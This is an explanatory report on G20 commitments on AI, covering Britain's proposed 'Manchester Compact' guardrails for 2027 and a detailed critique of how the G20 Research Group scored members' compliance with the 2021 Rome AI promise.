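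### What Britain proposes for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency after Miami and wants to go in nearly the opposite direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that AI would be at the top of the agenda, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
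- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these resembles the 2019 principle on robustness, and the OECD's 2024 revision even more. The demands for incident reports and outside checks go well beyond both Trieste and Chapel Hill. The announcement does not mention small firms. Burnham is concerned about the most advanced models, above all AI that could improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls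 for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally governments behind tighter financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, lists the obstacles: American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside the British government and very little time. Brown was also responding to a crisis that had already hit most members, while Burnham is asking them to act before a disaster. Any member that dislikes the compact can quote the sentence on national sovereignty that ministers agreed to at Chapel Hill three months before Burnham's announcement.

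## Whether governments did what the ministers promised

The closest thing to an audit of the AI promise made at Trieste is an assessment of the version G20 leaders made in Rome. The G20 Research Group and a partner institute at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration in Moscow scored each member's actions on that promise between 1 November 2021 and 14 October 2022. Their method comes from a sister group in Toronto that has reported on the G7 since 1996 (Rapson and Kirton, 2024).

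Warren (2021), in *The 2021 G20 Rome Summit Commitments*, counted 225 commitments that the leaders made in Rome, 26 of them on the digital economy. The monitors chose 21 to check. These reflected the summit's agenda and the host's priorities, and members could make measurable progress on them within a year. Two of the 21 were on the digital economy, the one on AI and one on problems such as privacy and security.

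### The test and the result

The G20 Research Group assessed the AI promise against the five policy areas that the 2019 principles recommend to governments. A member scored +1 if it took strong action in all five and aimed some of it at MSMEs or start-ups. It scored 0 if it took strong action in at least one area without meeting both conditions for +1, and −1 if it took no strong action. The group counted only concrete steps backed by money, legislation or new institutions, not statements of intent or international discussions.

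As written, this test is demanding, and arguably stricter than the promise, which does not say how much a government has to do. But the test leaves out the first half of the principles, on qualities such as fairness and transparency, so a government could earn +1 while running an unfair AI system of its own.

Ten members scored +1: Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Nine scored 0 and South Africa scored −1. The scores total 9, an average of +0.45 across the 20 members. The monitors convert this average, S, to a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1), which gives 72.5, rounded to 73 percent.

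By the monitors' own count, only half of the members fully complied. The 73 percent is neither the share of members that kept the promise nor the share of the promise that they carried out. If every member had scored 0, the result would still have been 50 percent.

The average for all 21 promises was also +0.45, so members did about as well on AI as on the rest of the Rome agenda. That average was well below the +0.72 for the 2020 Riyadh summit. The AI promise tied for 13th place with one on health data. Promises on "inclusive growth" and an "inclusive recovery" scored highest, at +0.90, and both are so broad that almost any government will have done something towards them. A promise to stop financing new coal power abroad by the end of 2021 had one of the two lowest scores, −0.35. Vague promises seem to be easier to keep, and the AI promise would probably have scored lower if the leaders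 had put a number or a date in it.

### Comparing scores over time

An earlier assessment, the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022), covers the period up to 22 June 2022. The average score was +0.30, or 65 percent, for AI and +0.37 for all 21 promises. By the final report, Brazil and France had risen from 0 to +1 and Saudi Arabia from −1 to 0.

The higher scores only partly reflect four months of progress. Brazil added measures in September, including a second round of a programme for start-ups. But France's score rose because the analysts found more evidence. All three measures in its final entry date from before the interim cut-off, and the analysts looked up two of them only in October. Saudi Arabia's higher score rests partly on a prize for AI and robotics that a non-profit body launched on 26 October, twelve days after the monitoring period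 ended.

Comparisons with later summits are even harder. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024) gave all 20 members +1 for that year's AI promise, an average of 100 percent. The average for all the monitored New Delhi promises was 85 percent, according to *India meets 72% of G20 2023 goals, slips below bloc average* (Chaturvedi 2024). But the leaders had promised only to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussions about how to govern it, so a government could comply largely by taking part. Argentina's entry, for instance, includes a resolution on AI that the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus, a kind of evidence that the test for Rome excluded.

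Different people also applied the two tests. Every analyst on the AI chapter for Rome belonged to the Moscow team, and the G20 Research Group has published its reports separately from that team since the New Delhi round. The jump from 73 to 100 percent therefore does not show that governments became more serious about AI. The next summit has no AI score to compare, because none of the 13 promises that Wu and Kaur (2025) assessed in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* was specifically on AI. The closest, on the transparency of digital platforms, scored +0.57.

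### What earned a full score

The G20 Research Group publishes the evidence for each score, so anyone can check whether that evidence meets the test. Two of the ten full scores look doubtful.

Argentina's entry is the longest, with 20 measures, but only four of them mention AI:

- The government and the Inter-American Development Bank launched a project on AI and data analysis in education.
- A ministry paid for 19 units to help small firms go digital. Each has to hold workshops on new technologies, and AI is one of the possible subjects.
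- The science minister met a Google manager in Israel to learn about that country's experience with AI.
- A public council held a workshop on an ethical and institutional agenda for AI.

The last two are discussions, which don't count under the test. The other 16 measures include a small satellite, a nanotechnology plant, better internet connections in one province and an exhibition with interactive games. Some of these could eventually help firms use AI, which requires internet connections and trained staff. But a test of AI policy is too easy to pass if almost any spending on science or technology counts.

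China's entry has the opposite problem. China may well have done enough to deserve +1, but the two items listed do not establish it. Both are about AI, and neither is clearly a strong action. The first is a foreign ministry paper on military uses of AI, which have little to do with small firms or the five policy areas. In the second, an official says that the industry ministry will support small firms and help some of them enter fields such as the metaverse, blockchain and AI, but this is only an intention, with no budget or law attached. The monitors nevertheless concluded that China had taken strong action in all five areas.

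The monitors also mistakenly scored some countries too low. Canada scored 0 because they found strong action in only one area and nothing for small firms. Yet its entry lists a regional fund for AI research and adoption, CAD80 million to teach children digital skills, and a bill to regulate AI. The first source cited for Canada is a government notice inviting small businesses to develop an AI tool for decryption. Germany also scored 0, based on a series of meetings in Cape Town. The monitors credited France with a EUR17.9 million programme for joint AI projects, some of them involving small firms, but omitted it from Germany's entry even though Germany was also funding it.

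South Africa scored −1 because the analysts found nothing on five government websites, which is weaker evidence than a record of a government refusing to act.

These judgements matter because there are only 20 scores. If Argentina and China had received 0, the average would have fallen to +0.35, or 68 percent. If Canada had also received +1, it would have been +0.40, or 70 percent. A few corrections would not change the average much, but the ranking of individual countries is close to useless. Germany's entry contains one measure and Canada's contains nine, yet they have the same score, and both rank below China, whose entry contains two.

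The scores show no obvious political bias, although a Russian state academy assigned them in the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia received 0, while the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all received +1. Uneven research explains the oddities in the scores better than bias does.

### Did the promise cause any of it?

Some of the measures the monitors list match the ministers' promises but did not result from them. The monitors' rule is to count only what members did after making the promise, but several entries include earlier actions. Japan's includes a workshop with the European Commission from July 2021, before the ministers met in Trieste, and Indonesia's includes a draft regulation on foreign investment in start-ups from January 2021. Turkey's national AI strategy came out after the meeting, but less than three weeks later, which is too soon for the declaration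 to have inspired it.

Measures with later dates can also have earlier origins. Two of Argentina's grant schemes date from 1 November 2021, the day after the Rome summit ended, so the government must have begun designing them earlier. France presented the second phase of its AI strategy a week later, but the strategy itself dated from 2018.

Some measures look like what the ministers had in mind. Japan's economy ministry published a guidebook in April 2022 to help small firms prepare for AI and start using it. Brazil offered BRL80 million in grants for AI projects in start-ups. Italy adopted a three-year programme of 24 AI policies, including support for start-ups, less than four months after hosting the Trieste meeting. Italy is the most plausible case of the G20 promise influencing a government, but Italian officials could easily have shaped the promise around plans they already had.

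None of the 20 entries quotes a government giving the G20 promise as its reason for acting. The promise may still have influenced policy, because officials can cite an international text internally without mentioning it in a press release. Better evidence would be a budget request or cabinet paper that cites Trieste or Rome, or testimony from the officials who wrote the policy.

Comparing G20 members with other countries would be of limited help, because many of those countries had adopted the OECD's version of the same principles. The Netherlands and Spain, both guests at Trieste, also belong to the European Union, which was negotiating its own AI law at the time. It would be very hard to find a country that resembled the G20 members but had not been exposed to the same ideas. The compliance scores can therefore show at most that a government's policy was consistent with the promise.

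### The monitors' own view

The G20 Research Group acknowledges many of these limits. It relies on public information and invites corrections. The monitors do not think one outside standard can fit every country, because governments have different budget calendars and legal systems and can act on the same promise in different ways. For promises that take years to carry out, a full score may require only visible progress. A −1 need not mean that a government was unwilling, and it may have good reasons to drop a promise if circumstances change.

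The monitors also say that an intention to act should count only when a promise is new, and that the standard should become stricter as members get used to it. By November 2021 the AI principles were more than two years old, so China's entry is hard to defend under that rule.

The monitors argue that scoring makes the G20 more transparent and gives researchers data on why governments keep some promises and not others, including causes that leaders could change. This is reasonable, especially since the G20 doesn't ask for national reports on AI. Without the monitors, a citizen who wanted to know what Indonesia or Mexico had done about the Rome promise would have had to search ministry websites in several languages. The dated, footnoted lists are more useful than the scores because readers can use them to disagree with the analysts.

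### Small firms and people offline

The ministers wanted small firms to catch up with large ones in using AI. A compliance score measures what a government did, and the monitors did not try to measure whether small firms caught up. They judge members against the exact words of a promise and deliberately set aside what would solve the underlying problem.

Surveys of firms come closer, but "catching up" can be measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose 5 percent of small firms and 25 percent of large ones use AI in one year, and 15 and 50 percent do a few years later. Small firms have gained in relative terms, because large firms were five times as likely to use AI at the start and are just over three times as likely at the end. But the gap has widened from 20 to 35 percentage points. A minister could cite the first comparison as a success, and a small-business association could cite the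 second as a failure. The ministers did not specify in the Trieste text which gap they wanted to close.

The scores and the surveys could also conflict without either being wrong. A government can earn +1 by opening a fund that few small firms use. Small firms in a country that scored 0 or −1 may still take up AI because a cheap product appears on the market.

The goal of universal and affordable internet access by 2025 is simpler to judge because it has a date. The world did not reach it. But the leaders had promised only to "promote" access, which a government could do sincerely while many people remained offline. The monitors did not include this promise among the 21 they scored. Even a good score would have been only weak evidence that governments had widened access, since access also depends on incomes, electricity and whether telecoms companies think it worthwhile to build networks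 in poor or remote areas.

Cause and effect are even harder to establish for AI, because ChatGPT came out about six weeks after the monitoring period ended on 14 October 2022. Any comparison between AI use in 2021 and in a recent year includes the effect of cheap chatbots that a small firm can use without its own data centre, specialist staff or government help.
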